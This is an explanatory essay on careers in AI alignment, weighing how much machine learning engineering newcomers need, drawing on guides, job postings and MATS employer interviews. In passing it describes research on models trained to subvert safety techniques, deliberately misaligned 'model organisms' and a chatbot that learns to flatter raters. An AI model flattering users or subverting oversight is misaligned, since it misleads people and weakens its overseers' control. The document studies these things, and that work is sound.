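# Should people entering AI alignment first build deep machine learning engineering skill?

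## What is being asked, and what does alignment work involve?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to keep AI from causing harm through malfunction or misuse. Employers and career advisers use the two names loosely, so advice about entering "AI safety" usually covers alignment too.

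People who want to join this work often hear that they should first become strong machine learning engineers. Machine learning engineering means writing, running and debugging the code that trains, modifies and tests AI models, from short experiments to large shared codebases. Building this skill can take from a few months to several years, which a newcomer could otherwise spend on mathematics, philosophy, computer security or policy.

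The field is small enough for such choices to matter. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimated that about 300 people were working in 2022 on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. The field has grown since, but in an October 2025 talk, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), still put the total effort ever spent on alignment research at a few thousand person-years (written up by Edmund Lau as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*). Many people want to help. UK AISI's fund for alignment research received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the first round of grants went to 60 of them.

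### What alignment researchers do

Irving puts the goal simply as having AI systems do what humans want, then notes that this leaves open which humans, on which topics, and what "want" means. Researchers disagree about the answers, but many of their tools work regardless of which answer is right.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that training can fail to give an AI system the goal its developers intended. In goal misspecification, developers train the system on an objective that only roughly matches what they want. For instance, a chatbot rewarded for answers that people rate highly may learn to flatter. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but is wrong in new situations. For instance, an agent trained on a video game in which the coin is always at the far right may learn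 to run right, and it will then miss the coin if someone moves it.

Some researchers study these failures by experimenting on current models. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job advertisement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists representative projects. In one, researchers train a language model to subvert a safety technique and measure how well it succeeds. This lets them find a technique's flaws in a laboratory, where a failure does little damage. Other researchers build "model organisms", which are models deliberately made misaligned to study how misalignment arises, or try to work out from a network's internal activity why it behaves as it does (interpretability).

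Other alignment work is mathematical. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes one such problem. A model can do well on its training loss, the number that training reduces, and still act unsafely elsewhere because the inputs change, an attacker supplies the worst possible prompt, or the reward was wrong from the start. Theorists want to know which features of the training process determine how a model behaves outside it, and whether developers could use those features to control that behavior. Much of this work needs no large training run. According to 80,000 Hours, many theoretical researchers spend much of their time proving theorems or developing new mathematical frameworks.

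Conceptual work involves even less programming. It involves reasoning about systems that nobody has built yet, and its claims are mostly judged by argument rather than by experiment. A well-known example is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the report themselves.

These kinds of work have separate names but depend on each other. Irving's example is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise the training of other AI systems on tasks too complex to check directly. In one version, two models debate before a human judge. The method uses only a model's outputs, so a model might still learn a shortcut that generalises badly, and catching that may take interpretability. Interpretability in turn requires people to judge which behaviour is good. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the open questions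 by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and invites researchers to go straight to their own subject. A single company can cover much of this range. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists Google DeepMind teams for interpretability, oversight, automated alignment research, causal modelling of incentives, risk assessment, misuse prevention and loss of control.

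Security and policy are closely related to this work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and divides technical safety research into four areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and making society resilient to failures. A security specialist would recognize much of this research, including confining AI agents to closed environments, defending them against hidden instructions, and tracing which agent did what. Policy matters because developers do not automatically adopt good methods. Casper and Mindermann note that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

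How central security is to alignment is an open question. Irving describes two possibilities. In one, a capable system will find and exploit any gap between what its developers specified and what they meant, so alignment is itself a security problem and defences must hold in the worst case. In the other, training tends to settle into regions of good or bad behaviour, and the task is to steer it into a good one. Irving thinks nobody yet knows which is true.

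### The research engineer

Research engineers do much of the engineering in alignment, building and running the experiments and tools that research depends on. Many laboratories draw no firm line between scientists who have the ideas and engineers who carry them out, although the job title suggests one. Anthropic advertises a single combined role. The nonprofit FAR.AI describes a large overlap between scientists and engineers in its job page *Research Engineer*, and it credits engineers as authors on papers.

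Andy Jones, writing from inside Anthropic in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), explained why the line between research and engineering had blurred. Researchers could once write a rough prototype and hand it to engineers to clean up. When they began experimenting on large language models, even the prototype needed serious software, so prototyping became an engineering job. *I'm an experienced SWE*, advice for software engineers from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, warns that the balance of machine learning and general engineering in jobs with the same title varies widely between employers.

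### Three levels of engineering skill

"Learn engineering" could mean a month's study or a career. Guides divide that range differently, but basic, working and deep levels cover most of what people mean. The simplest way to tell them apart is by what a person can get running and vouch for, whether or not an AI tool wrote the code.

At the basic level, a person can write and debug ordinary Python, the language used for most machine learning. Gabriel Mukobi's self-study guide *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (2022) equates this level with an introductory university course, plus the command line, version control and simple tests. Someone with these skills can send a few thousand prompts to an existing model, collect the answers and score them. Some research requires little more. For example, BlueDot Impact suggests checking whether a safety technique that works on one company's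 model also works on another's, or trying a published defence on new prompts. Its readers are experienced programmers, though, and research code is messy, so a beginner will probably be slower.

Someone at the working level can open up a model and change it. Two techniques show what this involves.

The first is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. If a table of weights W inside the model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million numbers in it. A less demanding method called LoRA keeps W fixed and learns a correction to add to it. The correction is the product BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. That leaves 65,536 numbers to learn, 1/256 as many, which is a large part of why individuals with modest hardware can run these experiments.

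The other technique, the linear probe, tests whether a model's internal state carries some piece of information, such as whether a statement is true. The researcher feeds in many statements whose truth is known and records the list of internal numbers, h, that each one produces. The researcher then finds weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. If the rule still works on new statements, the internal state carries the information. The model itself may not use that information, and knowing this is as much a part of the skill as writing the code.

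ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches both techniques in a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London. Participants also build a small language model, study reinforcement learning (training by reward), write evaluations and finish with a week-long project. The organisers look for applicants who already code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and the autumn 2026 course had about 30 places. Moving from the basic to the working level therefore takes about a month for someone who is selected and studies full time with teachers. It takes longer to learn alone. Mukobi allows 100 to 200 hours for each of seven stages, from first readings in AI safety to original experiments, which adds up to 700 to 1,400 hours, or 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week. These figures are rough, since Mukobi was not yet a research engineer and drew on other guides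 and on conversations with people in the field. At the upper end of the working level, an applicant can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, a test that 80,000 Hours quotes from Google DeepMind's safety team.

Deep skill means being able to change the code that trains a large model across many machines. Such a model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split the weights and the data among many, and the software has to keep them synchronized. In the simplest arrangement, each chip uses its share of the data to calculate how the weights should change, then the chips average the results and apply the same update. A mistake in the averaging may produce no error message and only make the model train a little worse, and somebody has to find the cause in a codebase that no single person has read in full. Jones put the size of such projects at hundreds of thousands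 to millions of lines, and proposed testing yourself by asking whether you could write a substantial change to a major machine learning library, now or after a month or two of effort. Work at this level often supports other researchers. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Reward Models Platform*, for example, describes a job building shared tools that turn days of manual experimentation into hours.

This last level is hard to reach at home. None of Mukobi's seven stages includes work on a large distributed codebase, and 80,000 Hours advises that the best way to become a good machine learning engineer is to get a job as one. So "go deep first" often means "take an engineering job first", which is a much bigger commitment than a course. Not every alignment job requires that level, though. For its alignment role, Anthropic asks for significant software, machine learning or research engineering experience,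 but lists work on complex shared codebases only among the things strong candidates may also have.

### Coming first and going deep

The usual advice combines two claims, that newcomers should learn engineering before other subjects and that they should keep at it until the skill is deep. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. A student who takes a five-week bootcamp and then starts designing experiments has put engineering first but hasn't built deep skill. A mathematician who finishes a doctorate and then spends three years on a laboratory's training software has built deep skill, but only after studying another subject.

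Different evidence bears on each claim. Order depends on what a little engineering makes possible early on, and on how hard it is to pick up later. Amount depends on what the next thousand hours of engineering would buy, compared with a thousand hours of something else. In a forum discussion of the 2021 post, Jones guessed that someone who already knows the relevant mathematics needs a few months of full-time work before machine learning stops being what holds them back from an engineering job. If that is about right, putting machine learning first costs such a person little, and the serious disagreement is over depth. (Learning to be a good programmer in general is a separate matter, and usually a longer one.)

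How much engineering skill someone needs also depends on the job. 80,000 Hours distinguishes research contributors from research leads. Contributors mainly carry out empirical studies and need to be very good at programming. Leads set direction, program less, and need more research taste, which is the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and which experiments would answer them.

People who give advice on the matter mostly hold one of four positions:

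- Engineering first: become a strong engineer, then choose a research problem.
- Just enough engineering, then research: reach the working level quickly and learn the rest in the course of real projects.
- Broad preparation first: study several of the relevant fields before specialising, so as to choose problems well.
- Start from strength: go further in whichever useful field you are already good at, and add engineering as the work requires it.

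Few writers fit any of these positions exactly. Jones made the case for engineers, but was addressing readers who were already strong engineers. 80,000 Hours comes close to the last position by recommending empirical jobs to strong software engineers and theory to strong mathematicians, but it expects nearly everyone to learn some programming.

People learn fastest from quick, accurate feedback. A programmer usually knows within minutes or hours whether the code runs, while a researcher may wait years to learn whether a question was worth asking. Engineering practice therefore takes place largely in what psychologists call a kind learning environment. It may or may not prepare someone for a wicked one, where feedback is late, misleading or absent.

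## Why are newcomers told to learn machine learning engineering first, and how much of it?

The advice was originally for people who could already program well. It later became a course of study for beginners, and much of the disagreement over how much engineering to learn comes from that change of audience.

### How the advice developed

Catherine Olsson, then an engineer at Google Brain, gave an early version of this advice in 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). Safety teams had begun to study some of their questions through coding experiments and were hiring people to run those experiments. Olsson wrote for readers with a technical degree or similar experience who could already pass a software engineering interview at Google but lacked practice in implementing and debugging machine learning algorithms. Olsson allowed at least 200 hours of focused work for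 this practice, and told readers to choose a subfield, read a few dozen of its main papers and reimplement some of the underlying algorithms. While practising, they did not need to invent anything, keep up with the latest papers or even work on safety.

The guide's example was Daniel Ziegler, who at the start of 2018 was a strong programmer with only basic knowledge of machine learning. Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, advised him on what to study. Ziegler and a housemate spent about six full-time weeks on deep reinforcement learning. They read 20 to 30 papers, spending about two hours on each, including discussion. They also wrote their own versions of a handful of algorithms, which took two to ten days each. They tried each algorithm on easy problems before moving to harder ones such as Atari games. When an algorithm only partly worked, they looked for bugs instead of just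 adjusting its settings. One of their versions performed nearly as well as OpenAI's published version. Ziegler then interviewed and got a job on the team.

Few newcomers start where Ziegler did. He had already left a machine learning doctorate at Stanford, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to an interview with the two engineers, and he prepared on the advice of the person running the team. The six weeks were the last part of a much longer preparation.

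Three years later Andy Jones argued that the need for engineering skill had become more urgent. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, and Jones thought researchers might find in it some of the problems they expected from later, more dangerous systems. They could now run experiments where they had previously only made predictions. Jones did not want experiments to become the whole field, but experiments required large amounts of custom software, and few people in AI safety had learned to handle it. This is why the test was whether you could write a substantial change to a major machine learning library.

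That was only half of the test Jones gave people in person. To pass the other half, they had to give a nuanced, carefully considered answer when Jones asked for their thoughts on AI and the future.

Jones was also recruiting people who were already good engineers. Every engineer at Anthropic at the time had been a great software engineer before joining AI safety. The strict requirements were that and being easy to get on with, while being able to read machine learning papers was a bonus. Jones had meant to write a companion piece for people who couldn't yet pass the test, but found it much harder than expected. The 2022 career guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* quotes a similar view from Anthropic, that the hard part is a long history of writing code and that machine learning is easy enough for the company to teach.

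Gabriel Mukobi's *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, from the same year, extended the advice to complete beginners. Its seven levels start with the arguments about AI risk, then cover Python, machine learning, deep learning and transformers (the network design behind today's language models). After that the reader reimplements published papers and finally runs original experiments. Mukobi had talked to researchers or engineers at seven organisations, including Anthropic and DeepMind, who all said that being able to read a recent paper and implement it efficiently was a sign of a strong candidate, and that practising this was a good way to build useful skills. Anthropic had called a long history of writing code the hard part, but the guide gives it a single level and suggests at least 100 to 200 hours.

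In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote career advice mainly for students and people early in their careers. He advised people with little research experience to find the best possible mentor above all, because alignment was short of mentors. He also told everyone, including people who preferred theory, to do hands-on work. He thought junior researchers should assume that conceptual work is useless until somebody turns it into code or a theorem, and should expect to do that themselves. The main exception was threat modelling, or working out how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe.

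Ngo advised learning engineering early but did not ask for years of preparation, and left open how far to take it. Ngo thought that people arriving from physics or mathematics often overestimate how deep a subject deep learning is, and that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start. Coding was a much more important prerequisite. For people entering AI governance, Ngo instead suggested picking one neglected topic and trying to become the expert on it.

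80,000 Hours was also advising people with no technical background by 2026. Zershaaneh Qureshi presented its view that these people can help with AI risk and that moving into the field can take months. This advice covers far more than alignment research, so it doesn't contradict Ngo.

### Do the reasons hold up?

The plainest reason to learn engineering is that experiments need code. An exercise from Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a sense of how much. A researcher has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then feeds them to a small model and records the internal numbers, h, that each prompt produces at a middle layer. The difference between the two averages is a "steering vector":

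v = (average h for happy prompts) − (average h for sad prompts)

The researcher then gives the small model new prompts. While it generates answers, the researcher's code replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push. Another model rates how happy the answers seem, and the ratings should go up.

The program is short, but there are ways to get it wrong. The first token of a prompt (a token is a word or piece of a word) tends to produce abnormal values, so Nanda advises leaving it out of the averages. The result also varies a lot with α, so someone who tried a single bad value might conclude that the method does not work on this model. Nanda also warns that open models need their input in particular formats. The wrong format may make a model only slightly worse, which is hard to notice but enough to corrupt the results.

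Anyone who runs experiments therefore needs enough engineering skill to recognise when a result comes from a mistake in the setup. That is a good reason to reach the working level. It is also a reason to build deep skill when the experiment involves training or modifying a very large model, which was the kind of work Jones had in mind. It gives someone who proves theorems little reason to learn engineering first.

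Engineers can also be useful early because they can work on someone else's question, as research contributors do. A newcomer can learn to carry out a project long before learning to choose one. In a 2022 update to Olsson's guide, 80,000 Hours added that people could enter the field knowing less about AI safety than the guide had implied.

How soon a newcomer can contribute depends on where they start. A strong software engineer might be a few hundred hours from a useful contribution, while a philosophy graduate who has never programmed is much further away. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* advises against aiming for pure software engineering roles unless you already have the skills, can gain them quickly, or could become world-class at software engineering but not at any of the alternatives. This is nearly the opposite of telling every newcomer to become a great engineer.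 Contributing also depends on someone having time to supervise you. If Ngo was right about the shortage of mentors, another three months of coding practice may help less than finding one.

Another argument is that newcomers can quickly find out by coding whether the work suits them. Ngo advised people to look for their strengths in concrete projects with fast feedback, and to watch how quickly they made progress. Mukobi's curriculum includes deep learning projects of 10 to 20 hours, which are short enough to serve as a trial. Mukobi suggests that people who make an honest effort and dislike it should consider policy and strategy instead.

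Such a trial can mislead, though. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* points out that people often enjoy work more as they get better at it, and that some have bad luck at first. More importantly, a coding project only tests whether someone suits coding. A person who enjoys it might be better at proofs or at drafting regulation, and if the first thing they try goes well, they may never find out.

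The last common argument is that the skill transfers to other jobs and lends credibility. Mukobi expects much of it to be useful in theoretical alignment, policy, information security and even operations. Ngo thought a small amount of visible AI expertise, such as a related degree or job, would help someone seeking a policy post. A modest level of skill seems enough to get most of these benefits, since policy work rarely requires someone who can repair distributed training code.

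Research employers want proof of ability, and Nanda considers public research the best credential because it is hard to fake. Anthropic tells applicants for its alignment role that they need no formal certifications, though it conducts every interview in Python. A finished project that others can inspect may therefore help a newcomer's credibility more than another course certificate.

### Nanda's timetable

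All of these arguments favour learning some engineering early, but only the demands of large experiments clearly favour learning a lot. Nanda bases a timetable on that distinction in his guide for people entering interpretability research, last updated in September 2025. He assumes readers know basic Python and have had an introduction to machine learning.

Nanda tells readers to spend at most one month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics. In that time they become fluent in linear algebra, write a small transformer from scratch and learn a few standard techniques, such as activation patching, well enough to code them. To see how activation patching works, suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". The researcher saves some of the model's internal numbers from the France run and pastes them into the same place during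 the Italy run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that part of the model carries information that affects the answer. Readers also skim many papers and study at least one closely. Nanda advises moving on after the month even though they won't feel finished.

They then spend two to four weeks on small projects of one to five days each. A good way to start is to reproduce a published result and extend it. For example, researchers have found that a single direction in a model's internal activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Checking this on a new model is fairly easy because the newcomer can reuse the original data. Applying the method to a concept other than refusal is harder. Nanda does not expect these projects to be original or publishable. Beginners should change their approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, and they should spend at least an hour after each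 project reviewing what went well and what they would do differently.

The next stage is longer research, in sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, the default is to drop the project unless it looks really promising. Nanda doesn't ask people to work seriously on having ideas and writing up results until this stage. One exercise is to list at least 20 ideas, score them privately out of ten, then compare the scores with a mentor's and discuss the largest differences.

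Beginners are told to start with the skills that give the fastest feedback, because they get more corrections in the same time. Feedback on debugging comes within hours, while feedback on choosing the next experiment takes weeks and feedback on research ideas takes months. Nanda therefore suggests that beginners take their ideas from papers or mentors while they practise the faster skills. Nanda still considers research taste rare and very valuable, and expects the faster skills to provide a better base for learning it.

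Nanda says this plan prepares people to start independent research, and often to join an academic laboratory, but that most industrial laboratories expect considerably stronger engineering. Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons Nanda's team turns down researchers who otherwise seem promising. Nanda has little advice for fixing this beyond working in larger codebases, ideally with more experienced programmers.

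### How far apart are the estimates?

Some employers ask for much more engineering experience than any course can provide. Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer, Interpretability* asks for five to ten or more years of building software, but only some experience of contributing to research. The practitioner's guide *How to be an AI safety research engineer* suggests about a year for training and job hunting combined, depending on background.

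| Source | Intended for | Time | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson, for 80,000 Hours | Strong software engineers | At least 200 hours | Interviews for machine learning engineering jobs |
| *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* | Beginners | 700 to 1,400 hours | Original experiments |
| Nanda | People with basic Python and machine learning | Up to 200 hours, then two to four weeks of small projects | Research sprints of one to two weeks |
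| *How to be an AI safety research engineer* | People changing career | About a year, including the job search | A job in AI safety |
| Anthropic's interpretability posting | Experienced software engineers | Five to ten or more years | Research engineering at a large company |

Mukobi's and Nanda's estimates are closer than their totals suggest. Nanda assumes readers already know Python and introductory machine learning, which take up two of Mukobi's levels. Without those two and Mukobi's first level, which is reading about AI safety, three levels remain before original experiments, or 300 to 600 hours. Nanda's month of basics and weeks of small projects come to roughly 300 to 400 hours at the same pace. They differ more on how to spend those hours. Mukobi has people reimplement at least five papers before asking their own questions, while Nanda wants them exploring open questions by the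 second month.

Mukobi's figures may be too low. Five papers in 100 to 200 hours is 20 to 40 hours each, whereas DeepMind's test for applicants allowed a few hundred hours to reproduce one typical paper. Part of the gap is probably because Mukobi asks readers to reproduce only a paper's main contribution and key results. Ziegler's estimate of two to ten days per algorithm, or 16 to 80 hours at eight hours a day, falls mostly between the two. A beginner should probably plan for the upper end of Mukobi's range or more.

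Five years in industry, at 1,800 hours a year, comes to 9,000 hours, which is between six and thirteen times as long as Mukobi's whole curriculum. In late 2025, interviewees told MATS Research, which trains alignment researchers, that building safety methods into companies' production models takes senior engineering skill, usually gained over years in industry. They said research roles are distinct from this work. Anthropic's alignment job posting, unlike its interpretability one, doesn't specify a number of years of experience.

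The interpretability posting also asks for years of experience building software, but lists experience with PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, only as something strong candidates may have. This fits what Jones wrote about Anthropic's early engineers, who brought deep software skill from earlier careers. An experienced programmer can follow the same route by adding a few months of machine learning, but a student starting from the beginning would delay alignment work by five years or more to qualify for one kind of job in it.

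### Could the detour speed up AI, or become permanent?

People usually build deep skill on the job, so those who want it may end up working on the systems that worry them. Olsson's guide suggested that readers who couldn't get a safety role might take another job that offered relevant experience and move later. Engineers who do this at a leading AI company may help it build more powerful models sooner, and they may never move to safety work.

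Both concerns have some support from career advisers. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* describes these jobs as among the best ways to gain AI-specific skills and standing, but it also lists drawbacks, including financial and social incentives and the risk of accelerating dangerous systems. In that review, Koehler (2023) argued that the vast majority of roles at such companies probably speed up AI progress, even outside research and engineering. A two-year plan could stretch as the engineer gets promoted, makes friends at work and comes to depend on the salary, and colleagues' views of the risks may start to seem more reasonable.

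One reply is that a single junior engineer barely changes the pace of AI, while the experience could make that person much more useful to alignment later. This may well be true, but alignment benefits only if the person moves into it. A count of how many people who took such jobs intending to move later did so would be better evidence than either side's intuition.

A better reply is that people can learn deep engineering elsewhere. A company that runs databases or payment systems also has a huge codebase and experienced programmers to learn from, and it does little to advance frontier AI. Some machine learning jobs outside safety teams also don't make models more capable. Olsson's guide pointed to groups that worked on verifying neural networks or learning from human feedback without calling it safety, and Olsson told 80,000 Hours in the accompanying interview that AI safety is "definitely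 not one field". However, learning from human feedback has since become a standard way of making commercial models more useful, so work connected to safety can still make models more capable.

People who stop at the working level mostly avoid the problem. Mukobi warns that safety research can itself advance AI capabilities, but expects that most of what readers do before reimplementing papers will be harmless. Those who take the detour still risk staying too long, wherever they work. Nanda tells doctoral students to look seriously at other opportunities at least every six months and to apply for some, which would be a sensible habit for these engineers too.

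### Can courses get in the way of research?

People who are good at courses can easily keep taking them instead of starting research, which has no syllabus or exercises with known answers. Nanda often sees entrants from academia spend months reading papers before they write any code, and Ngo saw physicists and mathematicians assume they needed long theoretical preparation. The long lists of resources in Mukobi's curriculum could encourage the same habit, although Mukobi tells readers to pick from the lists and to move on once their time would be better spent elsewhere. Mukobi also warns that people can specialise in research engineering too early.

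The case for more preparation is that beginners who start research too soon may produce false results and believe them. Nanda finds that novices often become confident in their ideas before they learn to recognise the bad ones, and warns that exciting results are especially likely to be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten exciting hypotheses is true, and that experiments give positive results for 90% of the true ones and, because of bugs and weak comparisons, 30% of the false ones. Out of 100 hypotheses, 9 true ones and 27 false ones will appear to succeed on average, so only a quarter of the positive results are right. If more careful engineering cuts the false positive rate to 5%, only 4.5 false ones will appear to succeed on average, and two-thirds of the positive results are right.

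Courses can teach some of those checks, such as comparing a new method with a simple one. People learn many others by running experiments and finding out why they went wrong, and small throwaway projects let them do that without losing much time. Ziegler thought the six weeks had been good preparation overall but wished for a little more time on the concepts and mathematics of machine learning, which supports a modest amount of extra study.

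Some coding practice mainly helps people pass selection. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* notes that training programmes such as ARENA and MATS often hold coding interviews that require applicants to write good code without AI help, even though people now use language models for coding all the time. It recommends practising on programming puzzles only when applying somewhere that requires it.

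## What do employers and training programmes say the field lacks?

Most of the advice so far has come from individuals describing their own route or team. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months, has looked more broadly by interviewing people who hire and fund researchers. It held 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024 and 23 more in the last quarter of 2025. Both times, employers mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly. By the second round, they also expected AI to take over much of that work within a few years.

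### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS conducted interviews to check a common claim that AI safety is short of research leaders above all. The interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, and each interview lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. The resulting study, *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* (2024), sorted researchers into three types.

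Iterators are strong experimenters who run many experiments, learn from each one and decide quickly what to try next. MATS's examples include Neel Nanda, whose timetable for beginners follows the same logic. Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link experiments to a theory of the problem and use it to set new directions. One example is Evan Hubinger, who leads a model organisms team at Anthropic. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but contribute most as managers or communicators who make other people more productive.

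Many experienced researchers fit more than one type, and all three types include people who can code. Most Connectors can design and run experiments. Iterators need more than engineering skill because they also have to decide which experiment to run next.

Interviewees' priorities depended on where they worked:

| Type of organisation | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
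| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The large companies' safety teams had a long backlog of experiments, and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Nearly every job at these companies required very strong software skills, because newcomers could get lost in the huge codebases. Small organisations had usually formed around one founder's ideas, so they wanted people to test those ideas and had little use for a second Connector. They began to need managers at around 20 staff. Funders of independent researchers saw plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals within a few established directions. University researchers also wanted Iterators most, though they valued Connectors more than the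 companies and small organisations did.

Small organisations ranked Iterators above machine learning engineers. They wanted people who could choose and interpret experiments, which takes more than engineering skill. Only the largest companies clearly asked for deep software skill in almost every role.

MATS decided to favour Iterators in its selection, partly because they are easier to train. Someone with proven technical ability and an interest in safety can take on a mentor's problem and produce something useful fairly soon, although someone from another field may need six months or more of study first. Iterators also contribute while they learn, since a team with a backlog can give a beginner an experiment to run. With enough experience, some can do a Connector's job.

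Connectors take longer to develop and have less to show along the way. Interviewees repeatedly said that, besides reading and running experiments, Connectors had to test their ideas in regular debate with other people in the field, who tend to be busy. Connectors are also hard to identify, and the most widely accepted method was for several experts to talk with a candidate over a number of weeks. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another ideas person, said there were many around "who don't actually have very good ideas".

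These are good reasons for a short programme to prefer Iterators, but weaker reasons for any particular person to become one. At the time, MATS had ten weeks with each participant, while someone with unusual conceptual ability may have years to develop it.

### What employers said in late 2025

John Teichman conducted the second round of interviews for MATS, mostly with founders and team or programme leaders. Interviewees described a shortage of senior people who could supervise juniors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the mentoring gets worse, so an organisation may have money to hire but nobody to supervise a beginner. Some larger organisations had enough supervisors but no permission to add staff.

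Organisations without spare supervisors hire people who need little supervision, and try hard to avoid bad hires. They trust most their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong reference from a colleague whose judgement they know, and rely less on credentials, interviews or even publications. For a newcomer who already codes reasonably well, three months of work with a respected researcher may therefore help more than three months of further coding practice. MATS exists to provide this kind of mentorship, so it has an interest in the finding, but Ngo gave much the same advice.

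At the largest AI companies, the engineers who put safety research into production have to improve one part of a model's behaviour without damaging others. For example, making a model refuse more harmful requests is not much use if it also gets worse at coding or following instructions. People cannot learn to make these trade-offs outside such a company, and the companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ. A newcomer who builds deep engineering skill elsewhere would still have to join one of these companies first.

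Interviewees also said that senior engineers got far more out of AI coding tools than junior ones. Senior engineers notice when a model has designed a program badly and tell it what to fix. Juniors often accept whatever it writes, and the code can become so tangled that someone has to rewrite it. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems.

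This evidence can support either side. Experienced engineers seem to become more valuable, which is a reason to build deep engineering skill. But people usually gain that experience in junior jobs, and the same employers expected to offer fewer of them.

Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experimental work. In a comment on the study, Teichman said that the AI companies still wanted Iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace Iterators' skills in a few years. They wanted people who were both Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with "extreme research taste". Teichman also reported a suggestion that new research directions would produce results sooner once AI could test them quickly.

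In policy, candidates mainly lacked experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed, how Congress differed from the executive branch, or how officials made rules. Interviewees thought people had to learn much of this on the job, for instance through an internship. Successful candidates could also work with people who disagreed with them and accept partial wins, which some good analysts found difficult.

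What employers wanted at the time changed less between the two rounds than what they expected to need later. They wanted Iterators both times. Their predictions showed no consistent direction in 2024, but by late 2025 most technical organisations expected demand for Connectors to grow. Demand for managers also continued, with more of it in policy. The comparison is rough because the second round covered a broader set of organisations and Teichman didn't formally check how well the 2024 findings had held up.

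### Can current employers say what the field needs?

Both studies summarise impressions. MATS promised the 2024 interviewees anonymity and reported their views as a consensus, so readers cannot tell how many people held each view or whether the best-informed ones disagreed. MATS describes the second study as a synthesis rather than a quantitative survey. The evidence on policy is especially limited, because MATS left governance organisations out of its 2024 analysis for lack of information and Teichman interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical work.

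Employers were also describing the jobs they had open. One reader of the 2024 study said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A company that has one will say it needs no more, even if the world would benefit from more companies. MATS in effect conceded the point, replying that it had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organisations because that depended on complicated questions of strategy. Teichman's study goes further and suggests that training people to set new research agendas may be worth more than supplying people to work on existing ones.

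A member of Anthropic's interpretability team thought the 2024 study had its priorities wrong even for current jobs. The team considered managers its most important hire because it expected a shortage of them to limit its growth. It was struggling to find people with research or engineering experience who were also keen to manage. The team member also thought the study undervalued research engineers. They said *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which the team searched for understandable concepts inside a full-sized Claude model, would have been "100% impossible" without engineers who could solve very hard problems.

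MATS replied that one manager makes room for five to ten Iterators, so a field can urgently need managers and still need fewer of them than Iterators. It also saw research engineers as similar to Iterators, and thought that building your own tools for experiments was good preparation for the job. I find the point about managers convincing, but in its reply on engineers MATS didn't address how much more software skill a project on that scale demands. That demand is the strongest argument in this exchange for advising newcomers to build deep engineering skill.

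Another reader suggested that adding more Iterators to a popular subject would have diminishing returns. MATS disagreed, saying that many interviewees had asked for about 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. It thought each interviewee's research programme could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators without the shortage of managers and, to a lesser extent, money. But if those are the limits, many of the extra Iterators will not find jobs until somebody hires the managers.

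Some critics rejected the whole approach, arguing that a training programme should not aim to supply whatever employers ask for if the field is heading in a poor direction. One imagined a field with 10,000 people working on interpretability and ten on the mathematical theory of agents. Nearly all the jobs, money and project ideas would be in interpretability, and nearly all the researchers would probably call it the most promising direction, whether or not it was.

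In the comments on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, a critic thought people studied current models because the work gives quick feedback and attracts money, even though it avoids the hardest parts of alignment. The critic wanted funders to support more of the promising newcomers who would tackle those parts independently. Another commenter replied that people can sometimes find a way to test a question that had seemed untestable, and expected useful research to come more often from simple experiments with surprising results than from whatever looked most promising in advance.

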